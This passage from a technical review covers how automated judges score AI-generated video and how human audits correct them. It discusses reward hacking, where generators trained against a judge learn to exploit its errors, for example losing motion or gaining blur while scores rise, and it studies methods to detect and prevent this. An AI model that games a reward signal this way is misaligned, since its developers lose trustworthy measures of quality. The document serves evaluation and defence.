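Refitting alone did not prevent the collapse. With a fixed target score for the generator and no further constraint, dynamic degree rose to 89.67 by step 300 and then fell to 19.44 by step 750. CORE therefore adds two constraints. The first stops rewarding higher scores once a generated video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt. The second pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one. In a comparison of variants, the first constraint kept motion near its original level, and the second raised dynamic degree by 12 to 15 points. Much of CORE's extra motion seems to come from copying the movement in real footage rather than from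 a better judge.

At step 600, CORE had a dynamic degree of 86.72 and the highest average over six VBench measures, 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. Its imaging quality fell to 64.40, almost as low as the 64.23 that Su and colleagues count as a sign of reward hacking in the run with a fixed judge. They attribute CORE's drop to the lower resolution of the real training videos. Two runs of the full method in the appendix average only 81.0 and 81.4 on the six measures at the same step, so the size of the gain is uncertain. All of these results come from VBench and VBench-2.0 rather than human ratings, so it isn't clear whether viewers would prefer CORE's videos to the original generator's.

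*SHIFT* (2026) also retrains its reward model alongside a video generator and adds rewards for motion. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses a related method, training an image generator with an adversarial reward. Human raters preferred the method's images for their aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. This result provides little evidence about loss of motion, the most common failure in video, because still images don't move.

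### Clearer labels and flatter scores

Another approach is to build a judge with fewer errors to exploit and then leave it fixed. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether a single video passed or failed on one quality, such as whether bodies keep their shape. Five annotators agreed more often on these verdicts (77.3%, alpha 0.49) than on choices between two videos (54.7%, alpha 0.35). The researchers then treated every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even if their prompts differed, which turned the labels into hundreds of thousands of training pairs.

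The usual Bradley–Terry loss would train the judge to score passing videos above failing ones, but it would place no limit on differences among the passing videos. The judge could give some of them very high scores because of an irrelevant feature, and a generator would then learn to produce that feature. Lian and colleagues therefore add pairs in which both videos passed. If the judge's scores for them differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

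$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 at $\Delta = 0$ and 1.55 at $\Delta = 3$.

In an invented example, a generator makes eight attempts at one prompt, seven good and one bad. The ordinary judge gives six of the good attempts a 5, the seventh an undeserved 8, and the bad one a 2. If training rescales the scores by their average and standard deviation, as Li and colleagues did, the overrated attempt gets +2.0, the bad one −2.0 and the others zero. Training then pushes the generator toward the overrated attempt as strongly as it pushes it away from the bad one. If the flatter judge gives the overrated attempt 5.3 instead of 8, that attempt gets +0.6, the other good ones +0.3 and the bad one −2.6, so the generator mostly learns to avoid the failure. The flatter judge doesn't help when all eight attempts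 are good, because the rescaling then enlarges even a tiny mistaken difference.

Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video generator, against both kinds of judge. The two judges were almost equally accurate on human labels for physical plausibility and deformed bodies, but the trained generators differed:

| | Judge's accuracy on human labels | Generator's human fidelity (VBench-2.0) | Generator's motion quality (reward model of Liu and colleagues) |
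|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Ordinary loss | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Loss with tied pairs | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The judges differed in accuracy by less than one point, which did not predict the difference between the generators trained against them. Agreement with people on a fixed set of videos is therefore a poor guide to which judge will make the better reward model. The generator trained against the flatter judge also scored higher on motion quality than the 0.161 reached by a generator trained directly on that score, so its gains are unlikely to have come only from exploiting its own judge.

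Even so, people checked only the judges. The trained generators were scored with automated metrics, which may miss the same errors as the judges. The human fidelity metric, for example, covers anatomy, clothing and identity, which are all easier to keep correct in a video with little movement.

### Checking before scoring

A judge that scores a video on overall impression may reward it for looking polished. *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by basing scores on separate checks. To assess whether a video follows its prompt, a language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions and weights them by importance. A vision-language model answers each question with evidence from the frames, and anything it can't verify counts as missing. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the video meets. For physical coherence, the questions are based on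 a list of the objects and actions in the video. A model writes this list without seeing the prompt, so that the list also covers things the prompt didn't ask for.

Running all these models on every video would take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues used them to label 29,348 videos and trained a smaller model, FIRM-Video-8B, on those labels. This judge reads eight frames and writes an explanation and a score in a single pass. It doesn't work through a checklist when it scores a new video, so it could still learn to write a plausible explanation for a score based on something else.

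Human experts checked the judge, FIRM-Video-8B, by scoring 250 generated videos from 1 to 5 on three qualities and resolving disagreements by discussion. The judge's average error was 0.78 points, compared with 1.33 for the model it was trained from and 1.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its advantage over Gemini comes partly from using the scale as the experts do, since the two rank videos about equally well on physical coherence, with Spearman correlations of 0.53 and 0.54.

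Zhang and colleagues then used the judge to select the best of eight videos. For Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, this raised the VBench total from 80.40 with random selection to 82.36, the highest total of any judge they tried. With another generator, the total was still rising at 16 candidates. These comparisons used VBench scores rather than human ratings, and 16 candidates are a mild test, since selection still works at 100 in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a generator against FIRM-Video-8B, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

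### Judges that remained accurate

Some judges keep agreeing with people after a generator is trained against them. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) trains language models to write code for short animations. Three vision-language models answer between four and twelve questions per scenario, and their majority vote sets the reward. For the smaller of two models, people agreed with the automated verdicts on 100.0% of videos before any training, 88.2% after training on examples and 88.7% after training on the reward, so the drop came before the reward was used. The perfect agreement at the start may only mean that the untrained model's failures were easy to recognise, since in one example it produced no playable video.

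A judge's agreement with human raters can stay stable even when the generator has learned to exploit the judge. Suppose that in every 100 videos, the judge wrongly fails ten and wrongly passes two before training, then wrongly fails two and wrongly passes ten afterwards. Agreement is 88% both times, but the judge now wrongly passes five times as many videos, which is the kind of error that reward hacking produces. Reporting wrongly passed videos separately would show whether the generator is exploiting the judge.

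Li and colleagues also found high agreement (92.0%) on pairs that included videos from the agent trained on their judge's scores. Human comparisons supported the gains that Liu and colleagues got with a constant penalty, so training on a judge's score can produce improvements that people notice.

In all three cases, training had limited room to search for the judge's errors. The animation models could change a video only by changing its code. Li and colleagues trained an agent that chooses tools and did not change the video generators. Liu and colleagues had their reward model label a fixed set of videos and trained only a small set of added weights, because longer training had damaged quality. Su and colleagues, by contrast, passed the judge's gradients directly into the generator, and those gradients specify which small changes raise the score. None of these studies varied the room to search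 while keeping the judge the same, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It suggests that a developer who trains a generator directly on a judge's gradients has the most reason to collect new human ratings during training.

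## How human audits check and correct a judge

Published agreement figures show how closely a judge matched human raters on other people's videos. A developer can use a human audit to measure the judge's error on her own videos. She collects new human ratings for a random sample of the clips it has scored, then uses the differences between the human and judge scores to correct the judge's result. Because human ratings are the standard, an audit cannot reveal mistakes that the judge and the raters share.

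### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose that a judge passes 80% of 10,000 clips from one generator, and the developer wants to know what share people would pass. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, starts from the judge's average and adds the average difference between people and judge on a small random sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right).$$

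Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's score for a clip and $s$ the human score, $N$ is the number of clips that only the judge has scored, and $n$ is the number that people have scored as well. The developer asks people about 200 clips and gets these results:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 135 (67.5%) | 25 (12.5%) |
| Judge fails | 5 (2.5%) | 35 (17.5%) |

People pass 70% of the audited clips and the judge passes 80%, so the correction is −10 points and the corrected estimate is 70%.

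The 200 human labels give 70% on their own, but adding the judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the sample had happened to contain easy clips, so that people passed 74% of them and the judge passed 84%. The labels alone would then give 74%. PPI would still give 80 + (74 − 84) = 70%, because it uses the judge's unusually high score on the sample to correct for the easy clips.

The variance of the estimate is

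$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n} = \frac{0.16}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.14}{200},$$

which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. For the labels alone it is $\sqrt{0.21/200}$, or 3.2 points. Getting from 3.2 to 2.7 without the judge would take about 290 labels instead of 200.

A judge whose scores correlate only weakly with the human scores would make the estimate noisier. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight, estimated from the audit, that shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes less informative. In a large enough sample, PPI is then never less precise than human labels alone. The best weight in the example is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, about what 325 human labels would give without the judge, instead of the 200 used.

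PPI corrects the average but not the score of any single clip. In the example, people would fail about 1,250 of the roughly 8,000 clips that the judge passed, and the corrected average doesn't identify which ones. PPI therefore helps a developer rank generators, but it doesn't correct the individual scores used to filter clips or reward a model in training.

### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judged clips, $n$ labels do the work of

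$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the example $\rho$ is 0.63, so the 200 human labels can be worth at most 330 labels. Having the judge score another million clips would hardly help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when people and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts, no other unbiased way of combining their verdicts does better.

Their main result is that if a judge agrees with people on at least half the items, but no more often than the evaluated model gets its task right, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels a developer needs.

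Judges that agree with people equally often can save different amounts of human labeling. Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 clips right, and a judge agrees with people on 900 of the 1,000. At best, the judge flags all 100 bad clips and wrongly flags 100 good ones, and each human label is then as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead flags 50 bad clips and 50 good ones, each label is as informative as 1.25 labels without it. A judge that passes every clip also agrees with people on 900, but it saves no human labels.

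The 70% example doesn't meet the condition, because the judge agrees with people on 85% of clips and the generator gets only 70% right. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit for such cases. Under that limit, PPI could in principle make each label worth four, because the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator (15% against 30%). The actual figure is only 1.65.

For video, the factor of two matters most for pass-or-fail checks that good generators usually pass, such as whether the requested object appears. On difficult physics, where generators often fail, a judge could be right more often than the generator and save more. The proof does not cover human ratings from 1 to 5. The formula with $\rho$ does hold for PPI on such ratings, though, so published correlations can be turned into rough savings. These are for the judges that Ma and colleagues compared with expert-adjudicated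 scores for physical adherence in robot and hand videos:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | 200 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 342 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 319 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.451 | 251 |
| VideoScore2 | 0.195 | 208 |

Even these correlations are probably too high for an audit of one generator. They come from clips by ten generators, so each partly reflects how easy it is to tell good generators from bad ones, which doesn't help the judge when all the clips come from the same generator.

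When raters choose between two clips, a judge that agrees with them 92.0% of the time has a correlation of 0.84 with their choices, assuming each generator wins half the pairs. With that judge, 200 human labels would be as informative as about 680 without it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agrees 73.6% of the time on edited clips with sound, they would be as informative as 257.

Measured savings on text are similar to the lower of these figures. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, present GLIDE, a software library for PPI, and test it on 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had labeled each conversation safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, labeled 65.5% of them risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts, and its correlation with their labels was 0.59. Martinon and colleagues hid all but 100 expert labels, estimated the share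 of risky conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times with different labels. With PPI, the estimate from 100 labels was as precise as one from 143 labels without it. Sampling and correcting separately within five areas of application, such as finance and programming, raised the equivalent number of labels to 157.

The judge's verdicts alone gave an interval less than half as wide, but it was centred on the wrong value and so rarely contained the true share. A developer who saw only that interval would have thought her estimate was unusually precise.

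Comparing two generators requires a different correlation, the one between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their automatic scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies this in machine translation, where people and an automatic metric score two systems' outputs for the same inputs. It shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of this correlation, so at a correlation of 0.6 the developer needs about 36% fewer labels.

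For video, this correlation could be well below the correlation for single clips. Suppose every generator does badly on crowds and well on landscapes. A judge that has learned only this pattern will correlate with human ratings of each generator's clips, but the pattern cancels out when comparing two clips made from the same prompt. The judge then reduces the number of human labels needed only if it can tell the two clips apart in quality.

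Gao and colleagues also checked how often the intervals contained the true difference between systems. On Czech–Ukrainian translations, 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, did so about 30% of the time. Adding human labels through PPI raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

### Biases that comparisons alone cannot reveal

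Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's own comparisons contain no information about the size of a suspected bias, such as a preference for a glossy look. A developer therefore cannot avoid paying for labels by adding gloss to the Bradley–Terry model, estimating its effect from those comparisons and subtracting it.

In their model, the judge prefers clip $a$ to clip $b$ with probability

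$$\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b + c\,(x_a-x_b) + \kappa\big),$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is the suspected feature (1 for glossy clips and 0 for others), $c$ is the judge's bias towards it and $\kappa$ is a preference for whichever clip comes first. Now add any number $\delta$ to the quality of every glossy clip and subtract it from $c$. All the probabilities stay the same. If a glossy clip beats a plain one by 1 on this scale, the glossy clip may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, or the two may be equally good and the bias 1. The glossy clip may even be worse by 1 and the bias 2. More comparisons cannot decide between these explanations, because all of them predict the same votes.

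Xu and colleagues confirmed this with language models judging text. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing $c$ made no difference to how well the model fitted, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Statistical software still produces a value for $c$ because the fitting method includes a prior assumption that quality is unrelated to the feature. The software then treats any part of the apparent quality that varies with the feature as bias.

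When that assumption is wrong, the correction discards real differences in quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. The method found 52% of the best summaries without correcting for length and 43% with the correction. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each question, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The correction helped when Xu and colleagues deliberately made wordiness unrelated to quality. In that test, it allowed five of the weaker judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, to find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers.

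If a video judge and people both prefer clips with a lot of movement, subtracting that preference from the judge's scores would push the ranking towards still videos.

A developer can measure position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, because $\kappa$ then changes the verdict while the two clips stay the same. Xu and colleagues extend this idea to other features by presenting the same content in two versions, one terse and one wordy. This removes the difference in quality, so the judge's preference between the versions measures $c$ directly.

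A video team could apply two colour grades to the same clip and ask the judge to choose between them. This would measure how strongly the judge favours one grade. Viewers may favour it too, so only human ratings can show whether the preference is a mistake.

A small set of trusted comparisons can also show whether a correction is worth making. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more comparisons, this rule never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions. But those decisions came from only 60 independent sets of items, so the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many helpful corrections, applying only 34% of them with ten comparisons and 59% with forty.

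### Working with the judge's error rates

PPI treats the judge as a black box. Another approach uses the audit to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. In the audit of 200 clips, people failed 60, and the judge caught 35 of those, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 58%. It wrongly failed 5 of the 140 clips that people passed, a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.6%. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the judge should fail a share

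$$R = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\theta$$

of all clips. It failed 20%, and solving for $\theta$ gives 30%, the same answer as PPI.

This calculation shows the developer something that a corrected average hides, namely that her judge misses four failures in ten. It is less precise, though. These are the standard errors for the example:

| Method | Standard error of the failure rate |
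|---|---|
| Solving for the rate with TPR and FPR | 4.1 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 3.2 points |
| PPI | 2.7 points |
| PPI with the best weight | 2.5 points |

Solving for $\theta$ does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate TPR and FPR, and makes no direct use of the 30% failure rate people found in the audited clips. With a more accurate judge, solving for $\theta$ can do better than ignoring the judge.

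*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's error rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below an agreed limit. It converts the limit into the failure rate the judge should report for a model exactly at that limit, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in the judge's TPR and FPR. In the example, with a limit of 35% and a 5% risk of approving a generator that should not pass, the converted limit is 22.7%, and the allowance lowers it to 18.6%. The judge reported 20%, so the generator does not pass, although it would have passed without the allowance.

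PPI would have approved it too, because the upper end of its estimate is 34.4%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that PPI is usually better at recognising a model that meets the limit. They accept this disadvantage because their method shows what is wrong with the judge, which helps a developer choose a different one.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, TPR and FPR together, so the estimate also uses the failure rate in the audited sample. They also restrict TPR and FPR to ranges, by default the intervals that have a 75% probability of containing each rate given the audit. In the example, TPR would have to lie between about 51% and 65%, and FPR between about 2% and 6%. These ranges keep the fit from settling on implausible error rates when there are few labels, but they bias the result if the true rates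 lie outside them.

On text, these limits reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced that error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both gains were largest when few labels were available.

As expected, the limits alone help only a little, because the ranges come from the same labels as the estimate. An earlier audit could supply narrower ranges, but only if the judge still makes the same mistakes on the new videos. For an overall pass rate, PPI with the best weight is the safer default, and the audit table gives a developer the error rates without any more labels.

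### Which clips to audit, and how many

The core of an audit should be a random sample of the clips the developer wants to draw conclusions about. If staff pick clips that look interesting, the average difference between human and judge ratings reflects their selection rather than the generator's output as a whole.

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 500 of 10,000 clips show liquids, a sample of 200 will include about ten. The developer can instead audit 100 clips with liquids and 100 without, as long as she weights the results by how common each group is. Suppose human raters fail 30% of the liquid clips and 10% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10%, or 11%. A plain average over the 200 clips would give 20%.

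Martinon and colleagues advise having at least 50 labels in each group before relying on the usual formulas for intervals, and using resampling methods when there are fewer. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a standard test combined with PPI produced false positives too often in small samples. A test that randomly swaps the two systems' labels was more reliable.

Auditors can also oversample clips on which the judge reports low confidence. In the GLIDE test, this raised the value of 100 labels only from 143 to 148, a smaller gain than dividing the conversations by area of application gave. With any sampling method, every clip needs some chance of selection, including those on which the judge reports high confidence.

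Some audits measure the judge's correlation with people rather than the generator's pass rate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose the sample for such an audit. It draws 20 random samples, computes the judge's average correlation with the other models in each, and picks the sample whose average is closest to that of the whole collection. People then rate that sample. On 15 text datasets, with models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

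The method assumes that when the judge's agreement with other models is typical on a sample, its agreement with people is too. For video, this is risky if the models share a blind spot. The estimate also lacks the guarantees of a random sample. The method seems better suited to choosing between judges early in a project than to a final audit.

Two generators being compared should receive the same prompts. In six translation datasets, Gao and colleagues found that giving the two systems different inputs increased the variance of the human comparison by 16% to 181% on average. With PPI, the increase was 11% to 167%.

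Raters should not know which generator made the clip or what score the judge gave it. Seeing the judge's score would pull their own scores towards it, and the audit would then understate the judge's error.

The number of people who should rate each clip depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the difference between the true score and the judge's score varies across clips with a standard deviation of 0.8, and each rating adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the developer collects 600 ratings, one for each of 600 clips, the standard error of the average difference is 0.05. With three ratings for each of 200 clips, it is 0.07. Rating more clips therefore gives a more precise average, but the developer still needs several ratings on some clips to measure how much raters agree.

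For rare defects, however, several raters per clip are better than one. If 2% of clips are defective and a single rater catches all of them but also wrongly fails 3% of good clips, the measured failure rate will be about 5%. Using several raters, or rechecking every clip that someone fails, would remove most of these false alarms.

The number of human labels in an audit should depend on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Estimating a 70% pass rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,100 human labels. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.63 with human labels reduces this to about 1,270 if it scores a very large number of clips. Halving the standard error still takes four times as many labels.

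Small audits are particularly weak evidence that a defect never occurs. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ clips is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, this chance is about 5%, so finding no failures in 300 clips is still consistent with a rate near 1%, or about 100 failures in 10,000 clips.

### When to repeat an audit

A correction is specific to one judge and one population of videos. PPI assumes that the audited clips and the rest come from the same population, and GLIDE cannot adjust for a shift between them.

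A new generator breaks this assumption even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can rank models in reverse order of quality when questions have two possible answers. Suppose that 100 prompts each ask for an object to float or sink, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 20 of them. Generators A and B both get the other 80 prompts right. Of the 20 that the judge gets wrong, A gets 5 right and B gets 10. B is better, with 90 correct videos to A's 85, but the judge marks 95 of A's videos correct and only 90 of B's.

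| | Truly correct | Judge's score | Judge's score with the correction from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Generator B | 90 | 90 | 80 |

The judge accepts generator A's 15 errors because it makes the same ones, and it marks A down only on the 5 prompts where A is right and the judge is wrong. Generator B shares fewer of the judge's errors, so it gets a lower score. The judge assesses 80% of each generator's videos correctly, but it overrates A by ten points while its overall score for B is accurate. Applying the correction from last month's audit of A to both scores would underrate B by ten points and still rank A above B, though B is better. A fresh audit of B would show that its score needs no correction.

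Ma and colleagues produced RoboJudge's ranking of 17 generators without new human ratings, so the ranking is open to the same kind of error. So is any leaderboard that applies an old correction to new generators.

A judge also needs an audit when its version or the frames it receives change, because either change can alter its mistakes. RoboJudge-9B agrees with people much less outside robot and hand videos, which suggests that a new kind of prompt calls for an audit too.

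Audits are most urgent during training, but the speed of change varies. Su and colleagues' generator lost most of the motion in its videos over hundreds of steps, but when they removed the anchor, the videos blurred after only 15. For the models that write code for physics animations, agreement with people hardly changed during training on the reward.

These rates differ so much that no fixed audit schedule would suit all of them. A better plan is to audit before training, again after a small number of updates, and then at intervals that depend on how much the correction has changed. Each audit should use videos from the current version of the generator.

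Small spot checks between full audits will reveal only large changes. In the 200-clip example, the difference between people and judge has a standard deviation of 0.37 across clips, so a check of 50 clips would have to show a change of about 12 points to clearly exceed chance. A stable result from such a check is therefore weak evidence that the old correction still holds.

### Sending only doubtful clips to people

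Some teams use people to correct individual verdicts rather than averages. They let the judge decide when it is confident and refer the other clips to human raters. Suppose a judge is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 clips, and it gets 5% of those and 30% of the other 2,000 wrong. It makes 1,000 errors in total. If people review the 2,000 doubtful clips and get them all right, 400 errors remain, so reviewing a fifth of the clips removes 60% of the errors.

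Nobody reviews the 400 remaining errors. A judge's confidence comes from the same frames as its verdict, so if no sampled frame shows a brief defect, the judge can be as confident as it would be with a flawless clip. It can also misread a frame and still be confident. Reviewing more of the doubtful clips would not catch these errors. If all 400 are bad clips that the judge passed, the reported pass rate will be four percentage points too high.

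Referral can also distort comparisons between generators. Dorner and colleagues point out that if the judge abstains more often for some models than for others, this can introduce bias. For example, the judge might refer 30% of the clips from a generator with an unfamiliar style to people, but only 10% of the clips from an older one. People would then correct many more of the new generator's scores, and the two totals would combine human and automated scores in different proportions.

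A few hundred extra labels are enough to estimate how many errors remain. If the developer also audits 200 random clips from the confident group, she should find about ten errors, for an estimated error rate of 5% with a standard error of 1.5 points. She still wouldn't know which of the unaudited confident verdicts are wrong, but she could correct the pass rate and decide whether the filter is good enough.

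The auditor also has to choose how confident the judge must be to decide alone, and whichever rule does best on the audit data will look more accurate than it is. Suppose she divides the judge's confidence scores into 20 bands, all with a true error rate of 10%. She audits 50 clips from each band and lets the judge decide alone in the ten bands with the fewest errors. By chance, those ten will show an error rate of just under 7% in the audit, but their error rate on new clips will still be 10%.

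Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, analyse this problem from an outside auditor's side. A vendor claims that *some* rule for accepting the judge's verdicts keeps, say, 90% of items with an error rate of at most 10%. To refute the claim, the auditor has to show that every permitted rule fails, since the vendor could switch to another one. They prove that the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of separate bands a rule may combine, when that number is large. It also grows when the rule may reject more items. In simulations with up to four bands, the increase in labels due to this freedom was 4.4 times smaller when the rule had to keep 90% of items than when it had to keep only half.

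A developer can avoid most of this burden by choosing a single cut-off on one set of audited clips and measuring its error rate on a fresh set.

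## Aesthetic judgements without a correct answer

A human audit treats people's ratings as correct, but it is less clear that questions of beauty or style have correct answers. Automated judges also tend to do worse on these questions. In the Loupe test, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the raters' majority less often on aesthetics than on any other quality.

### What a judge of beauty could be right about

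The simplest standard is the average preference of a population. A developer picks a group, such as adults who watch short videos on their phones, and counts the clip that more of them prefer as better. This standard suits a company that sells to that group. It also makes the automated judge's verdict testable, because the developer can ask a large random sample of the group which clip they prefer.

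The clip with the highest average rating can be nobody's favourite. Suppose half the viewers like fast cutting and half like slow. Each gives a 5 to clips in the style they like and a 1 to clips in the other style, and everyone gives a medium-paced clip 3.5. The medium-paced clip has the highest average, because the fast and slow clips each average 3. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, a paper on image generators, that the team behind the generator Flux Krea criticised popular aesthetic reward models for this kind of compromise.

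David Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste" treats the joint verdict of good critics as the standard. These critics have sound sense and fine perception, have practised and compared many works, and are free of prejudice. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. A film editor may likewise notice that a cut comes three frames too early, while other viewers only feel that something is wrong.

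The key proves that the two men tasted something real, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. Hume accepted that good critics can differ because of their temperament, age or country, without either being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. A developer who follows Hume also needs a way to recognise good critics that doesn't depend on whether they like the right videos, and a reason why viewers who enjoy something else should care what those critics think.

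If someone requests a clip for personal use, their preference may be the only one that matters. Guo and colleagues argue that people use image generators as creative tools, much like photo-editing software. They say a generator may follow majority taste by default, but an explicit request should override it. Personal preferences seem fairly stable, since the WorldJen annotator who rated every pair twice usually made the same choice both times.

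However, a user may not know what she wants until she sees it. Her taste may also adapt to the tool. After a year with a generator that prettifies everything, for example, she may come to prefer what it makes. Guo and colleagues call this adaptation "reversed alignment". Developers also have few ratings from any one user, and they still need some way of combining users' preferences to rank generators for everyone.

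Perhaps there is no fact about which clip is better beyond the spread of responses. On this view, if 70% of raters choose clip A and 30% choose clip B, a judge that calls A "better" makes an unsupported claim. The view assumes little and keeps minority tastes on record. But it makes it hard to call any response a mistake, even when a rater judged the music instead of the picture. People also give reasons for their tastes and sometimes change their minds after hearing someone else's reasons, which would be strange if there were nothing more to these judgements than the vote count.

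A developer has to decide whose ratings go into the human reference and know what a vote means, even if she leaves the philosophical question open. A streaming service that wants a default style can sample its viewers, a tool for professional colourists needs ratings from colourists, and an editing app needs ratings from the person using it.

### When a rater would accept either answer

Rating indeterminacy occurs when a rater can find more than one rating of the same item reasonable. Unlike disagreement, it can affect a single person. The 2024 paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* traces it to ambiguous or vague instructions. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context, as when raters must choose the "better" clip without knowing whether to consider the prompt. It is vague if a central concept, such as "cinematic", has no clear definition.

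Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show how this can mislead someone choosing a judge. They distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater must select one option, from a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. The two are related by

$$O = F\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ lists the shares of raters with each response set, $O$ lists the shares of forced choices, and $F$ gives the probability that a rater with a particular response set picks each option. For two clips, with raters who toss a fair coin when they accept both, this becomes

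$$\begin{pmatrix} O_A \\ O_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \theta_{A} \\ \theta_{B} \\ \theta_{AB} \end{pmatrix}.$$

There are three unknown shares on the right and only two observed shares on the left, so the votes don't determine what raters accept. All of these groups would split 70–30 in favour of A:

| Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Forced votes (A–B) | Find B acceptable |
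|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 70–30 | 30% |
| 55% | 15% | 30% | 70–30 | 45% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 70–30 | 60% |

In the top row, 30% of raters find only B acceptable, so releasing only A would leave them with nothing they like. In the bottom row, everyone accepts A, and all 30 votes for B come from raters choosing at random. More forced votes would give a more precise estimate of A's 70% share but would not show which row is right.

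A judge and a rater can also have the same response sets but make different forced choices. Suppose raters say whether each of 100 clips has an appealing style. They find only "yes" reasonable for 40 clips, only "no" for 30, and either answer for the other 30. When forced to choose, the raters say "no" to those last 30. Judge X has the same response sets as the raters but says "yes" to those 30. Judge Y's response sets contain only "no" for those 30, and it also gets 10 of the other 70 clips wrong. The developer wants to discard only clips that nobody could reasonably call appealing, and collects each judge's response sets.

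| | Agreement with people's forced choices | Correct decisions to keep or discard |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 70% | 100% |
| Judge Y | 90% | 60% |

Forced-choice agreement favours Y, although X is perfect for the job.

To see how much this matters with real models, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on eleven text-rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets. The human ratings contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a probability, $\beta$, that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis for a range of values of $\beta$.

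They then picked the best judge according to each measure of agreement and tested how well it decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how many outputs have some property. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by comparing response sets. Using measures such as percentage agreement and kappa led them to pick worse judges even when $\beta$ was small. Using one version of KL divergence to compare the full distributions of forced choices worked almost as well as comparing response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

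The models handled indeterminacy very differently, with estimated values of $\beta$ ranging from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. On that task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries best. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

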